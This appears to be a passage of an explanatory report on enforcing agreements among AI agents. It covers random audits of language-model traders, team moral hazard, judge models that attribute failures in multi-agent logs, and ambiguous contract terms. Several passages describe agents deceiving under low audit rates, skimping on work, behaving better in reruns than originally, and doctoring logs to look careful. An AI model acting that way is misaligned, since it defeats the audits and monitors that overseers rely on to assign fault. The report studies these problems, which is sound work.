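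The following figures apply these formulas to five equally successful agents with c = 0.5. They leave out the audits that AdaAudit makes while it is still estimating q.

| | Fixed rate of 1% | AdaAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Audits in 1 million rounds | 10,000 | About 8,200 |
| Audits in 10 million rounds | 100,000 | About 10,600 |
| Most value that can be lost in total | 2,000 | 25 |

Running ten times as many rounds adds only about 2,400 audits, because agents have a lot to lose in almost all the extra rounds. In the last thousand or so rounds, AdaAudit audits every winner.

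The result is purely theoretical. The loss under the fixed rate occurs in every equilibrium, while AdaAudit is guaranteed to perform this well in at least one equilibrium and may do worse in others. Dai and colleagues extend AdaAudit to audits that contain random errors or that agents can distort. The scheme assumes that the planner is bound to its plan and that exclusion is permanent. Permanent exclusion is hard to ensure on an open market where agents can change names.

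### Two language models and a random check

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested random audits of language models. Two agents running GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, played a trader and a risk manager. The trader knew the true purpose and risk of a proposed trade, and the risk manager had to approve or reject it. In one condition the trader sent only the proposal. In the other it added a short explanation and claims in a fixed format, such as whether the trade was a hedge and whether its risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited with a set probability, and audits made no errors. Each configuration ran for 200 trades with each of five random seeds.

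About half the trades fell just inside the risk limits, and these were the most interesting cases. When these trades came with claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of them at every audit rate. Without claims, it approved about 9% of them when it never audited and none when it always audited. The average joint payoff with claims fell slightly as audits increased, from 1.64 when it never audited to 1.54 when it always did.

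These results support structured claims more than they support audits. The risk manager had instructions to reject borderline trades without claims, which explains much of the difference. All the borderline trades were also compliant by design, so they contained no violations for an audit to deter, and approval was just as high without audits.

In a second set of runs, more relevant to deterrence, Bańka and Chudziak kept the audit rate at 30% and varied V, the trader's gain from getting a bad trade approved, and L, its penalty for being caught in an audit. In their model, cheating stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches V/(V + L), ignoring the small cost of writing the claims.

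| Gain V | Penalty L | Detection rate needed | Bad trades among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

An audit rate of 30% is too low to make cheating unprofitable in the first two rows, and far too low in the second. A trader that maximised its payoff would have cheated in both, but almost no bad trades got through in any row. The audits' effect on payoffs therefore can't explain why so few got through. The model may have had little tendency to cheat, or the approval rules may have stopped most bad trades without an audit.

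Bańka and Chudziak also varied how much each audit covered. Checking one randomly chosen claim led to about as few bad approvals as checking all four (0.6% against 1.0%), which they attribute to the deterrent effect of spot checks. But the single-claim audits never found a problem, and as an even weaker threat than full audits, they should have deterred even less. They write that unaudited traders were more deceptive when the temptation was high, but they report high-temptation figures only for the 30% audit rate. An experiment can show that audits deter language models only if the trader cheats often when nobody checks, and in the main runs bad approvals were below 1% even without audits.

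## Finding who broke the agreement when many agents took part

When a job has only one supplier, an auditor just has to decide whether that supplier complied. If one supplier extracts the records, another checks them and a third writes the report, the buyer may know that the job went wrong without knowing whose work to audit. Attribution means deciding which of several agents, if any, caused a failure or broke the agreement.

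### Why sharing the output is not enough

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied a group that can observe only its total output and divides all of it among its members. He proved that no way of dividing it makes the best level of effort an equilibrium.

In a simple example, two agents produce output equal to their combined effort, and an effort of e costs an agent e²/2. Joint value is highest when each agent supplies an effort of 1, where the marginal cost of effort equals its marginal output of 1. They then produce 2 at a total cost of 1, for a joint value of 1. If they share the output equally, each gets only half of what it adds, so it supplies only 0.5. Output falls to 1, total cost to 0.25, and joint value to 0.75.

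Larger teams lose more of the value they could create. With n agents and equal shares, each supplies 1/n, and their joint value is 1 − 1/(2n) instead of the n/2 it could be. Ten agents, for example, create 0.95 out of a possible 5.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) restates the proof that a cleverer sharing rule doesn't help. Suppose one of two agents cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9, which saves it 0.095 and lowers output by 0.1. Nobody can tell which agent did it, so to deter this the rule must take at least 0.095 from each, or 0.19 in total. But a rule that always pays out exactly what the team produces can take away only 0.1. This rules out every such rule based on output alone, including those with thresholds or bonuses.

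The transfers in Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts also sum to zero, but the contracts avoid this problem because the enforcer sees what each agent did. If the enforcer in Cleanup could see only how clean the river was, it would be dividing a shared result among the agents, and they would clean too little.

### The outsider who keeps the penalty

The agents' total pay has to be able to fall by more than their output does. Suppose each agent gets 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. An agent that supplies 1 is left with 0.5 after the cost of its effort, and one that cuts back loses its pay, so full effort is an equilibrium. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because an agent producing all the output alone would bear a cost of 2 for pay of 1. After a shortfall, someone outside the team takes the output. Holmstrom sees this as a new role for the principal, and as an advantage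 of firms that partly separate ownership from labour.

The outsider profits when an agent falls short. If one agent supplies 0.99 instead of 1, the outsider keeps 1.99. The agent loses 0.99, so the outsider could bribe it with 1 and still keep 0.99.

*Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) describes a smoother scheme, in which pay rises steadily with output and the outsider collects fixed payments. In the two-agent example, each agent would pay 1 in advance and receive a payment equal to the whole output, 2. Each has a full incentive to work, and the outsider breaks even. But the outsider now pays out twice what the team produces, so it still gains when output falls. If an agent cuts its effort to 0.9, the outsider gains 0.1 and the agent loses only 0.005, so a tiny bribe would be enough to persuade the agent to do so.

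A program could destroy the money instead, as with forfeited bonds. On most jobs, though, the outsider is the client. A buyer that pays three suppliers only for a good report is already using a scheme that doesn't balance the budget, but it also has a reason to call the report bad. Holmström's result applies in full to agents with no client, such as a group that pools its computing time and shares the proceeds.

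*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether language models free-ride as this theory predicts. An agent can answer its own question and earn 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to uncover a hazard that threatens another agent's decision. In one version, scripted partners ensure that uncovering the hazard is worth 1 to the team, so the team gains if the fee is below 0.65. But an agent that gets half of that value gains only if the fee is below 0.15.

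GPT-5.6 Sol always paid the fee when the private gain was slightly positive and never paid when it was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of the decisions where paying would cost it more than it gained, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. In explaining their choices, they sometimes put the other agent's safety first. Fable 5 was less generous in the full game without scripted partners, where it paid 56% of the time when the fee was zero and 6% when it was 0.15. Its teams never succeeded in that game.

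### Faults that leave different traces

A team can do without an outsider if its evidence distinguishes one member's deviation from another's. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, give a condition now known as pairwise identifiability, which requires that no deviation by one player lead to the same probabilities of publicly observed outcomes as a deviation by another. If sufficiently patient players have strategies that meet this condition, they can sustain any feasible result that leaves each player better off than it could guarantee itself. The results also cover one-off games in which players can pay each other.

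Suppose an extractor and a checker work on the records, and each saves 15 by skimping.

| | Good report | Missing fields | Duplicate entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Extractor skimps | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Checker skimps | 50% | 10% | 40% |

An enforcer that sees only whether a report is good or bad cannot tell the two faults apart, because either one raises the chance of a bad report from 20% to 50%. To deter both agents, it has to take 50 from each after a bad report, and the total of 100 must leave the team. If one agent paid the other, the one receiving the money would gain from a bad report.

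If the enforcer can also see what is wrong with the report, the extractor can pay the checker 50 for missing fields, and the checker can pay the extractor 50 for duplicates. Skimping then costs either agent an average of 15. When both are careful, the payments cancel out on average, and no money leaves the team.

The number of pairs of agents to tell apart grows quickly, from 3 in a team of three to 45 in a team of ten. A clear division of labour helps identify who is at fault. In an example from Rauh (2018), an employer who finds pins without sharp points presumably knows which worker is responsible. After a bad evening at a restaurant, it is harder to tell whether the food or the service was at fault. The designer of a team of agents can likewise give each agent a part of the job whose failure is distinguishable from the others'.

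An enforcer can sometimes punish a violation without knowing who committed it. *Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) shows that identifying someone as statistically innocent can be enough. For example, the evidence may show that the extractor or the checker was at fault, but not the writer. Both suspects can then pay the writer, which punishes the guilty one and keeps the money in the team. In the paper's model, a mediator also varies what the group does, because different behaviour exposes different deviations.

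*Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (Obara and Rahman, 2006) presents an earlier version of this idea, in which team members receive different information, which can include secretly making one of them the principal. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) describes a contract that motivates the monitor even when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor sees the results. Private instructions are easy to give to software agents. An operator could have the extractor plant faults for the checker to find, like those that keep an auditor alert. This would fail if the two agents shared a memory or had a common owner who could see both sets of instructions.

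### Three suppliers and one failed job

Now suppose the buyer has much poorer evidence and learns only that the job failed. Three suppliers each skimp with probability 0.1. Each one that skimps independently causes the job to fail with probability 0.4, and the environment does so with probability 0.1.

Each supplier skimps and causes a failure with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The job succeeds if neither the suppliers nor the environment cause a failure, which has probability 0.9 × 0.96³ ≈ 0.796, so it fails with probability of about 0.204.

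If a particular supplier skimps, the job fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.96² ≈ 0.502. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this supplier skimped, given a failure, is

0.1 × 0.502 / 0.204 ≈ 0.25.

The probability that nobody skimped is 0.9³ × 0.1 / 0.204 ≈ 0.36.

So at least one supplier probably skimped, but each is three times as likely to be innocent as guilty. An enforcer that acts only against a supplier that is more likely guilty than not would never act. A failure alone would meet that standard only if the suppliers skimped more than a third of the time.

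Suppose skimping saves a supplier 15, as before, and a failed job costs the buyer 100. If the other two suppliers are careful, a supplier that skimps raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.46. Its care is therefore worth 36 to the buyer, more than twice what it costs the supplier.

Strict liability makes suppliers pay for a failure whether or not they were careful. If the three divide the buyer's loss equally, each pays 33.33 after a failure. Skimping then adds only 0.36 × 33.33 = 12 to a supplier's expected payments, so all three skimp. This is Holmström's problem again, because each supplier bears only a third of the harm it does. The buyer could instead hold one lead supplier liable for the full 100. That supplier would do its own part carefully, but it would still have to motivate the other two.

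A collective penalty charges each supplier more than its share of the loss, at 15/0.36 = 41.67 each, or 125 in total. Since this is more than the buyer lost, some of the money should go to someone other than the buyer. Even when everyone is careful, each supplier pays an average of 4.17 per job for failures the environment causes. The penalty also works only if the suppliers trust one another to be careful. If two of them skimp, care by the third lowers the chance of failure only from 0.81 to 0.68, which saves it 5.40 in penalties, so it skimps too. To make care worthwhile whatever the others do, the penalty would have to be about 116 each.

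Holding suppliers liable only for their own fault requires an investigation. Suppose an investigator names one supplier after every failure, and only that supplier pays. Suppose also, for the next table, that at most one supplier skimps, and that the investigator picks one at random if none did.

| Chance of naming the supplier that skimped | Fine needed | Average cost to a careful supplier |
|---|---|---|
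| 33% (a guess) | 125 | 4.17 |
| 53.5% | 70.50 | 2.35 |
| 74% | 48.85 | 1.63 |
| 100% | 35.16 | 1.17 |

Even a mediocre investigator greatly reduces the burden on careful suppliers. But at 74% accuracy, each supplier must still post a larger bond than under the collective penalty, so the collective penalty may be the only workable choice when suppliers can't post large bonds.

Part of the problem is that the investigator must always name exactly one supplier. If a perfect investigator could also clear everyone, a fine of only 32.61 would be enough, and careful suppliers would never pay it. But if all three suppliers skimp and only one can be fined, each has a good chance of escaping the fine, so skimping by all three remains an equilibrium even with a perfect investigator. Fining every supplier that skimped removes this equilibrium.

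Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, analyses the "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one after a bad result. In this example, two suppliers drawn at random would each pay 62.50 and the third would collect 125. The draw costs a supplier nothing on average, so it would not deter a program that considers only its average payoff. But to a supplier that counts penalties double, the draw is as bad as losing 41.67, which is enough to deter skimping without any money leaving the team. Rasmusen finds that, among contracts that balance the budget, this one can achieve the best outcome under the widest range of conditions.

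### How well judge models name the responsible agent

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later studies use. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. A judge model reads the log of a failed run and must identify the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive error.

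With GPT-4o as the judge, reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the right agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going through the log step by step worked best for finding the right step, but was accurate only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would name the right agent 29% of the time in the automatically generated teams and 12% in the hand-built system. The task is also hard for people. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them.

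Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors spread through a run, or persist in a loop, before choosing among a few suspects. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark that gives the judge each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a dedicated model on labelled failures.

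| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, generated teams | Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, reading the record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, also rerunning the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues | 81.0% | 63.3% |

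The scores come from different tests and are not directly comparable. The judge in the TraceElephant rows also knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the scores for reading alone fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. Liao and colleagues report a lead of 3.45 points over the previous best method for identifying steps on the hand-built part of Who&When, but that part has only 58 failures, so the lead amounts to two failures. Their judge was still GPT-4o, so most of the progress on that benchmark since 2025 comes from better methods. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher, but none of these results uses them.

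The column for agents overstates how useful the verdicts are to an enforcer. An agent usually acts many times in a run, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step. If a contract penalizes a particular act, such a verdict blames the right agent for an act that may not have broken the contract.

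Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, examine how information passes from one agent to another. In one example, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Tracing the answer's source leads back to the program, which was right. Their method therefore checks whether each agent used its source faithfully, and separates new errors from inherited and repaired ones.

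The researchers tested this method on 1,228 failed runs. It identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than reading the whole log at once. Knowing only which steps depended on which gave mixed results, but adding the checks on how agents used their sources improved accuracy on all four sets of runs where the researchers compared the two approaches. On three of those sets, examining 13% to 23% of the possible handoffs worked at least as well as examining all of them.

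### Causing a failure and breaking a contract

These benchmarks were built to help developers repair systems, and they define blame accordingly. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones adjusted to be correct. If several errors qualify, they blame the earliest. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the error and did not.

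Suppose the extractor drops some records and the checker doesn't look for gaps, though that is part of its job. The extractor is responsible under the first of these definitions, and the checker under the other. A contract could easily have forbidden both failures, in which case both agents broke it.

The definition used by Liao and colleagues has another gap, because it lets the rest of the run continue after a correction. If the extractor and the checker each make a mistake that would ruin the report on its own, correcting either one still leaves a failed report, so neither mistake is decisive under this definition. In the three-supplier example, about 8% of failures have more than one sufficient cause.

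Some breaches do no harm. About half the skimping in that example happens on jobs that succeed, so an enforcer that investigates only failures never looks at it. Even after a failure, one in five suppliers that skimped did not contribute to it. Failure without a breach is even more common, since 36% of failures follow careful work by everyone. Who&When contains no such cases, because its annotators had to name a responsible agent for every failure. A judge with a perfect score on it could therefore still blame an agent whenever the environment caused the failure.

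*ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose builders inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes. Because every failure has a culprit, the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often a judge would accuse an agent when none was at fault.

Most judges also estimate what caused a failure without testing it. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), for example, the judge only reads the log and estimates which correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues let their judge rerun the system from suspected points, which raised step accuracy by 3 percentage points. An enforcer could rarely do this with agents that belong to different owners, because it would need access to all their systems. An agent might also behave better in the rerun than it did originally.

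Other work comes closer to what a contract requires. According to *DCFA* (2026), the TRAIL benchmark identifies every error in a run, whether or not it was decisive. *CatchBench* (2026) describes AgentRx, a benchmark with 170 annotated failures that looks for steps that violate stated constraints. The test cases in *POIROT* (2026) include faults in more than one component, and a verdict is correct only if it identifies exactly the right set. The 289 cases in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allow several expert views of which steps caused the failure, with the reasons for each, rather than a single correct answer.

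An enforcer should therefore ask who broke the agreement before asking whose error was decisive. Proof of a breach is enough to justify a fine meant to deter skimping. To compensate the buyer for a loss, the enforcer must also show that the breach caused it. Asking a judge model only for the decisive error mixes the two questions and can make a careful supplier pay for an honest mistake.

These scores all come from agents with no money at stake in the verdict. In *POIROT*, the agents audit one another to find the fault. If an agent found at fault lost its bond, each agent would have a reason to accuse the others and to make its own work look careful in the log.

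### Agents built on one model

The three-supplier calculation assumes that suppliers skimp independently. But three copies of one model, given similar instructions, may all take the same shortcut on the same job. Suppose they all skimp together on one job in ten and are all careful otherwise, so each still skimps 10% of the time. After a failure, there is a 47% chance that all three skimped and a 53% chance that none did, so there is no single supplier to identify as responsible.

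Comparing the suppliers doesn't help either. Holmstrom also analyses relative performance evaluation, which means judging each agent against others doing similar work. This is useful if they all face the same messy data, because the comparison removes the effect of shared bad luck. But it also removes the effect of shared fault, so if all three copies skip the same check, none looks worse than the rest.

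Shared errors also weaken checking. If one checker misses 20% of the errors in a report, adding a second that independently misses 20% would cut the share missed to 4%, but adding a copy that misses the same errors would leave it at 20%.

The judge may share the agents' blind spots. In the generated teams of Who&When, every agent ran on GPT-4o, which was also the judge in the main experiments. Liao and colleagues also got their best results with GPT-4o, which identified the right step in 50% of failures in those teams, compared with about 40% for the three newer open-weight models they tried. GPT-4o may have done better because a model recognises its own kind of mistake, or because the researchers developed their prompts on it. Rerunning the method on another model's failures would help to separate these explanations.

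If one operator owns all three copies, the enforcer doesn't have to find the culprit. It can fine the operator, which keeps whatever the copies save by skimping. In the original three-supplier example, a single fine of 63.80 deters the operator from letting any of them skimp. Separate owners would have to face fines totalling 125, and might still all skimp if each expected the others to.

Copies of one model are harder to deal with when they have separate owners. The owners may all have told their agents to be careful and still see the same fault in each. The cause may then be the model's training, and the model's developer is usually not a party to the contract.

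## Ambiguous terms in natural-language agreements

An enforcer that knows exactly what every agent did may still be unable to say whether any of them broke the agreement, because the words of the agreement may not settle what it required. Suppose the contract for the records job says that "the supplier shall take reasonable care to check the records". This clause can cause trouble in several ways:

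- "Check" is ambiguous, meaning that it has more than one distinct reading. It could mean looking for contradictions within the file, or comparing each record with the document it came from.
- "Reasonable care" is vague, meaning that it has no sharp boundary. A supplier that opens no records has not taken reasonable care, and one that checks every record twice has. Nobody can say exactly where between the two reasonable care begins.
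- The clause also leaves gaps, which are matters it has no term for at all. It does not say whether the supplier must correct the errors it finds or only list them.

Ambiguity, vagueness and gaps overlap. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites Richard Posner's observation that any ambiguity can be redefined as a gap. The distinction is still useful because the enforcer's task differs in each case. The enforcer resolves an ambiguous term by choosing between readings that the parties could have meant. With a vague term, it has to decide which cases the term covers, and with a gap, it has to write a term or refuse to.

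### A dispute in which nothing is hidden

Suppose a complete log shows that the supplier ran a format check on all 1,000 records and compared 60 of them with their source documents. The buyer, the supplier and the enforcer all accept the log. The buyer says reasonable care required more comparisons, and the supplier disagrees. An audit can't settle the dispute, because all three already know what the supplier did.

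*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario based on the American case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. A contractor has insurance for claims that arise from his "landscaping" work. He installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard, and the family later sues him successfully over their daughter's injuries. Everyone knows what he built, but whether the insurer has to pay depends on whether building it was landscaping.

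The contracts in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments cannot produce such a dispute, because their formulas leave nothing to interpret. Someone must later interpret parts of a contract written in English, so the optimality theorem applies only if actions are visible and the parties know how the enforcer will interpret them.

A supplier that is unsure how much work an ambiguous term requires may do too much or too little. Suppose each comparison costs the supplier 0.10 and the buyer wants 100 of them, which a precise clause would require. If the contract instead asks for "reasonable care", the enforcer's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, and the supplier loses its fee if it falls short.

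| Fee at stake | Comparisons if the contract requires 100 | Comparisons under "reasonable care" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 150 |
| 12 | 100 | 0 |

At a fee of 20, each comparison between 50 and 150 cuts the chance of losing the fee by one percentage point. That is worth 0.20 to the supplier and costs 0.10, so it keeps going until it is completely safe. At a fee of 12, complete safety would cost 15, which is more than the fee, and anything less is an even worse bargain. The supplier therefore makes no comparisons, although it would have made 100 under the precise clause. (If thresholds near 100 were more likely than extreme ones, the supplier might stop somewhere short of complete safety.)

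### Why parties choose vague terms

Legal scholars call a term a rule if it fixes the required conduct in advance ("compare 100 records with their source documents") and a standard if it leaves the enforcer to decide what conduct is required ("take reasonable care"). Arbel and Hoffman summarise Robert Scott and George Triantis as arguing that precise terms cost more to draft, while vague standards shift that cost to enforcement. In a 2006 article, Scott and Triantis model precision as an investment with diminishing returns. They argue that many apparent gaps are deliberate, because a broad standard is cheap to write and leaves the details to a court.

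Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends on how often the parties will use the term. Suppose a rule costs 50 to write and 1 to apply in a dispute, a standard costs 2 to write and 30 to apply, and one job in a hundred ends in a dispute. The rule is then cheaper only if the parties use the term for more than about 166 jobs. If a language model cut the cost of writing the rule to 5, that threshold would fall to about ten jobs. But if a judge model also cut the cost of applying the standard to 2, the threshold would rise to 300. Cheap language models could therefore lead agents to choose either kind of term.

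Parties also leave terms ambiguous for reasons other than cost. Arbel and Hoffman describe parties who know that they disagree about a contingency but would rather sign the contract than resolve the disagreement, which is how many "best efforts" clauses come about. A party may also stay silent because asking for a more precise term would make it look litigious. For example, a supplier that asks for a detailed definition of skimping might well worry its buyer.

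A standard can also be too vague to enforce. In *Varney v. Ditmars*, a New York court held that a promise of a "fair share" of profits was too indefinite and refused to supply the missing term. A rule can be precise but measure the wrong thing, like the record count that drew effort away from the hard cases.

### How many distinctions a contract should draw

Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, ask how precise a contract should be when each distinction between actions is costly. Their model has a principal and an agent, as in the hidden-action problem, but the agent also has a private type, such as its productivity. Types and actions are continuous. The agent prefers higher actions, like a customer that would use more of a service than it paid for, and the opposite case works the same way.

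1. The principal chooses an evidence structure, which specifies the set of evidence that each possible action would generate.
2. It offers a menu of promised actions, each with a payment.
3. The agent picks an item from the menu or walks away. If it stays, it takes an action, which may differ from the one it promised.
4. If that action generated evidence that the promised action could not have generated, the principal can prove a breach and the agent pays a large fine. Otherwise, the enforcer treats the agent as having complied.

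Telling action z apart from action x costs g(x, z), which is always positive. Let γ(x) be the sum (strictly, the integral) of these costs over every z that the evidence can tell apart from x. The principal may pay two kinds of cost, each with its own g:

front-end cost = ∫ γ(x) dx

back-end cost = ∫ γ(x) dQ(x)

Q is the distribution of actions that agents actually take. The front-end cost covers work the principal does before anyone acts, such as drafting, so it weights every possible action equally, including those nobody will take. The back-end cost covers gathering proof afterwards, so it weights actions by how often they occur.

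If there are only front-end costs, every optimal evidence structure is coarse, meaning that it sorts the actions into finitely many classes and the principal cannot prove any difference between two actions in the same class. A menu with finitely many items is then optimal. This holds however small the costs are, even though drawing every possible distinction would cost only a finite amount. If there are only back-end costs, some optimal evidence structure has infinitely many classes, and every optimal one does unless the principal would want only the lowest and highest actions anyway. If there are both kinds of cost, the best contract is again coarse, given a further condition on the shape of the principal's objective.

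Front-end costs have this effect because, as distinctions get finer, the benefit of adding another shrinks faster than its cost. Suppose the contract already distinguishes two actions that are a distance t apart, and the principal considers adding one between them. The gain is at most proportional to t³. The cost is proportional to t², because the contract must separate everything just above the new action from everything just below it. If the gain were 20t³ and the cost t², then at t = 0.2 the new distinction would be worth 0.16 and cost 0.04. At t = 0.05 the gain and the cost would be equal, and the principal would stop there. Halving the cost would move that point to t = 0.025, allowing about twice as many distinctions but still a finite number.

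With only front-end costs, the number of classes is at most

6 + ⌊3x̄J²f / (gK)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here x̄ is the highest possible action, g is the lowest cost of telling any two actions apart, and f is the highest density of types. J and K describe the virtual surplus, which is the total gain from an action less what the principal must leave to the agent because of its private information. J is the most that this surplus curves as the action changes, and K is the least that a higher type adds to the value of a higher action. The bound does not depend on how steeply the surplus rises with the action, which Corrao and colleagues call the stakes of contracting. They offer this as a reason why even billion-dollar contracts contain phrases such as "reasonable care".

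The result applies better to tiers of service than to that phrase. The model's coarse contract has a few clearly defined classes, and in the basic version everyone knows in advance what the enforcer will find. A supplier under this contract would never have to guess a threshold, unlike the supplier in the example above. An extension allows the enforcer to make random errors and reaches the same conclusions, but it assumes those errors rather than deriving them from the wording.

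The result implies that cheaper drafting should lead AI agents to write more detailed contracts. Rinehart (2025) draws this conclusion in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, though he also expects proving a breach to remain a problem. But as long as drafting costs anything, the theorem implies that the best contract will attach no consequences to some differences in conduct.

### Contracts in English and in code

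Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared the two forms. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a game for two language-model agents on a board of 4 × 4 squares. Both start in the top left corner and try to reach the goal in the bottom right. Moving onto a square costs a chip of its colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the goal. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and otherwise it scores nothing. The prompt tells each agent to be selfish.

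In the main version, players cannot hand over chips directly. They promise to pay for a certain number of each other's moves, and either can later refuse to pay. On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only one player needs help.

Before the first move, the players have eight turns to negotiate a contract, which takes one of three forms:

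- In a compiled trading contract, the players agree which squares each will pay for. A judge model turns their agreement into a structured list, both players accept the list, and a program makes the payments. A player that cannot pay when required scores zero.
- In a natural-language trading contract, the players negotiate about the same things, but nobody writes a list. The judge model rereads the whole conversation at every turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
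- In a points contract, each player promises up to 20 of its points to the other if it finishes. The judge model writes the terms down, and a program applies them at the end.

Without a contract, players refused 32% of the payments they had promised. On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 61% of games with no contract, 79% with compiled trading contracts and only 46% with natural-language contracts.

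The evidence suggests that the judge model, Qwen-3-235B, did not cause the low figure. Wyse and colleagues found three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved, an error rate of 0.26%, and in each case it had confused a square in the contract with a nearby one. They did not count moves that the judge wrongly refused, so this rate does not fully measure its accuracy. However, both forms of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, and in a version with ordinary trading, the players made almost the same number of moves under each form. Frequent wrongful refusals would probably have produced a difference.

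Wyse and colleagues attribute the gap to what the players did outside the contract. The contracts covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two, so the players had to arrange further payments. With a natural-language contract, they proposed 1.4 such arrangements per game and accepted 0.7. With a compiled contract, they proposed 3.0 and accepted 1.4. When models declined to trade, they cited their existing contract 94% of the time in the natural-language games and 74% in the compiled ones. The researchers conclude that the players relied too heavily on contracts that did not cover enough. Missing terms may be easier to see in a short list than in a long conversation, which could explain the difference, but the researchers did not test this.

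The effect varied a lot between models, as these results for all 80 boards show.

| Model | Promised payments refused, no contract | Both finished, no contract | Both finished, natural language | Both finished, compiled trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 55% | 76% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 65% | 86% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 95% | 62% | 94% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 71% | 65% | 69% |
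| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 44% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 26% | 29% | 68% |

Natural-language contracts did the most damage to Haiku and Maverick, which already cooperated well without a contract. The contracts helped GPT-4.1 and the larger Qwen model, which did not cooperate well without one.

Compiled contracts helped most when the partner was unreliable. In a few games between different models, GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other. GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points without a contract, 22.8 with a natural-language contract and 54.0 with a compiled one.

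These are small or older models, and apart from those few games, each played only against a copy of itself. Most played each board once with each type of contract. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 five times per board, its rate of joint finishes varied by 10 percentage points under natural-language contracts, more than under any other arrangement. The contracts also contained little to interpret. A promise to give a red chip at row 2, column 1 has one reading, so the judge's low error rate is almost no evidence of how it would handle a term like "reasonable care".

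### When code hides the question

Compiling works in CT-Bench because the players negotiate over squares and chips. Disputed legal wording is harder to compile. In an early attempt, *Ambiguity is the last thing you need* (Chivers and Curran, 2024), GPT-4 was asked to turn the language at issue in a set of English court cases into C#, an ordinary programming language, and the program's output was compared with the court's decision. Chivers and Curran report the same result in five cases, a partial match in two and the opposite result in three.

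Even the five matches are weak evidence. GPT-4 took the wording from the judgments, which also contained the courts' answers. Chivers and Curran chose the cases by hand, and some concerned wills or statutes. One of the two researchers also has an email address at Jylo, whose software the study used. The programs are more informative than the score. In *Rainy Sky v. Kookmin Bank*, the dispute was about whether a bank's guarantee covered refunds if a shipbuilder became insolvent. The program adds interest to the maximum refund but contains nothing about insolvency. In another case, the function that checks whether a claim qualifies always returns "true".

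A program for the records job could likewise contain a variable called "reasonable care" and pay the supplier whenever it is true. The code would run without ambiguity, but someone would still have to set the variable. Chivers and Curran encountered this problem with a statute. The program for it needed a user to enter "true" or "false" before it could produce an answer. They left gaps out of the comparison because there was nothing to translate. One gap was in a lease that did not say whether a tenant who left early would get back prepaid rent.

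### How consistently language models read terms

A judge model that sets that variable should at least give the same answer each time. Purushothama and colleagues tested this by putting 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models in nine phrasings, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and a choice between two options. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict under all nine phrasings. Three models gave the same answer for every scenario when asked the plainest version of the question.

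GPT-4 did best but was unanimous on only 5 scenarios. With the most favourable phrasing and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, its output predicted the majority view of ordinary readers 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. The test was hard because some phrasings contained double negatives, which confuse people too. The researchers also chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, so the results are a poor guide to the models that agents would use in late 2026.

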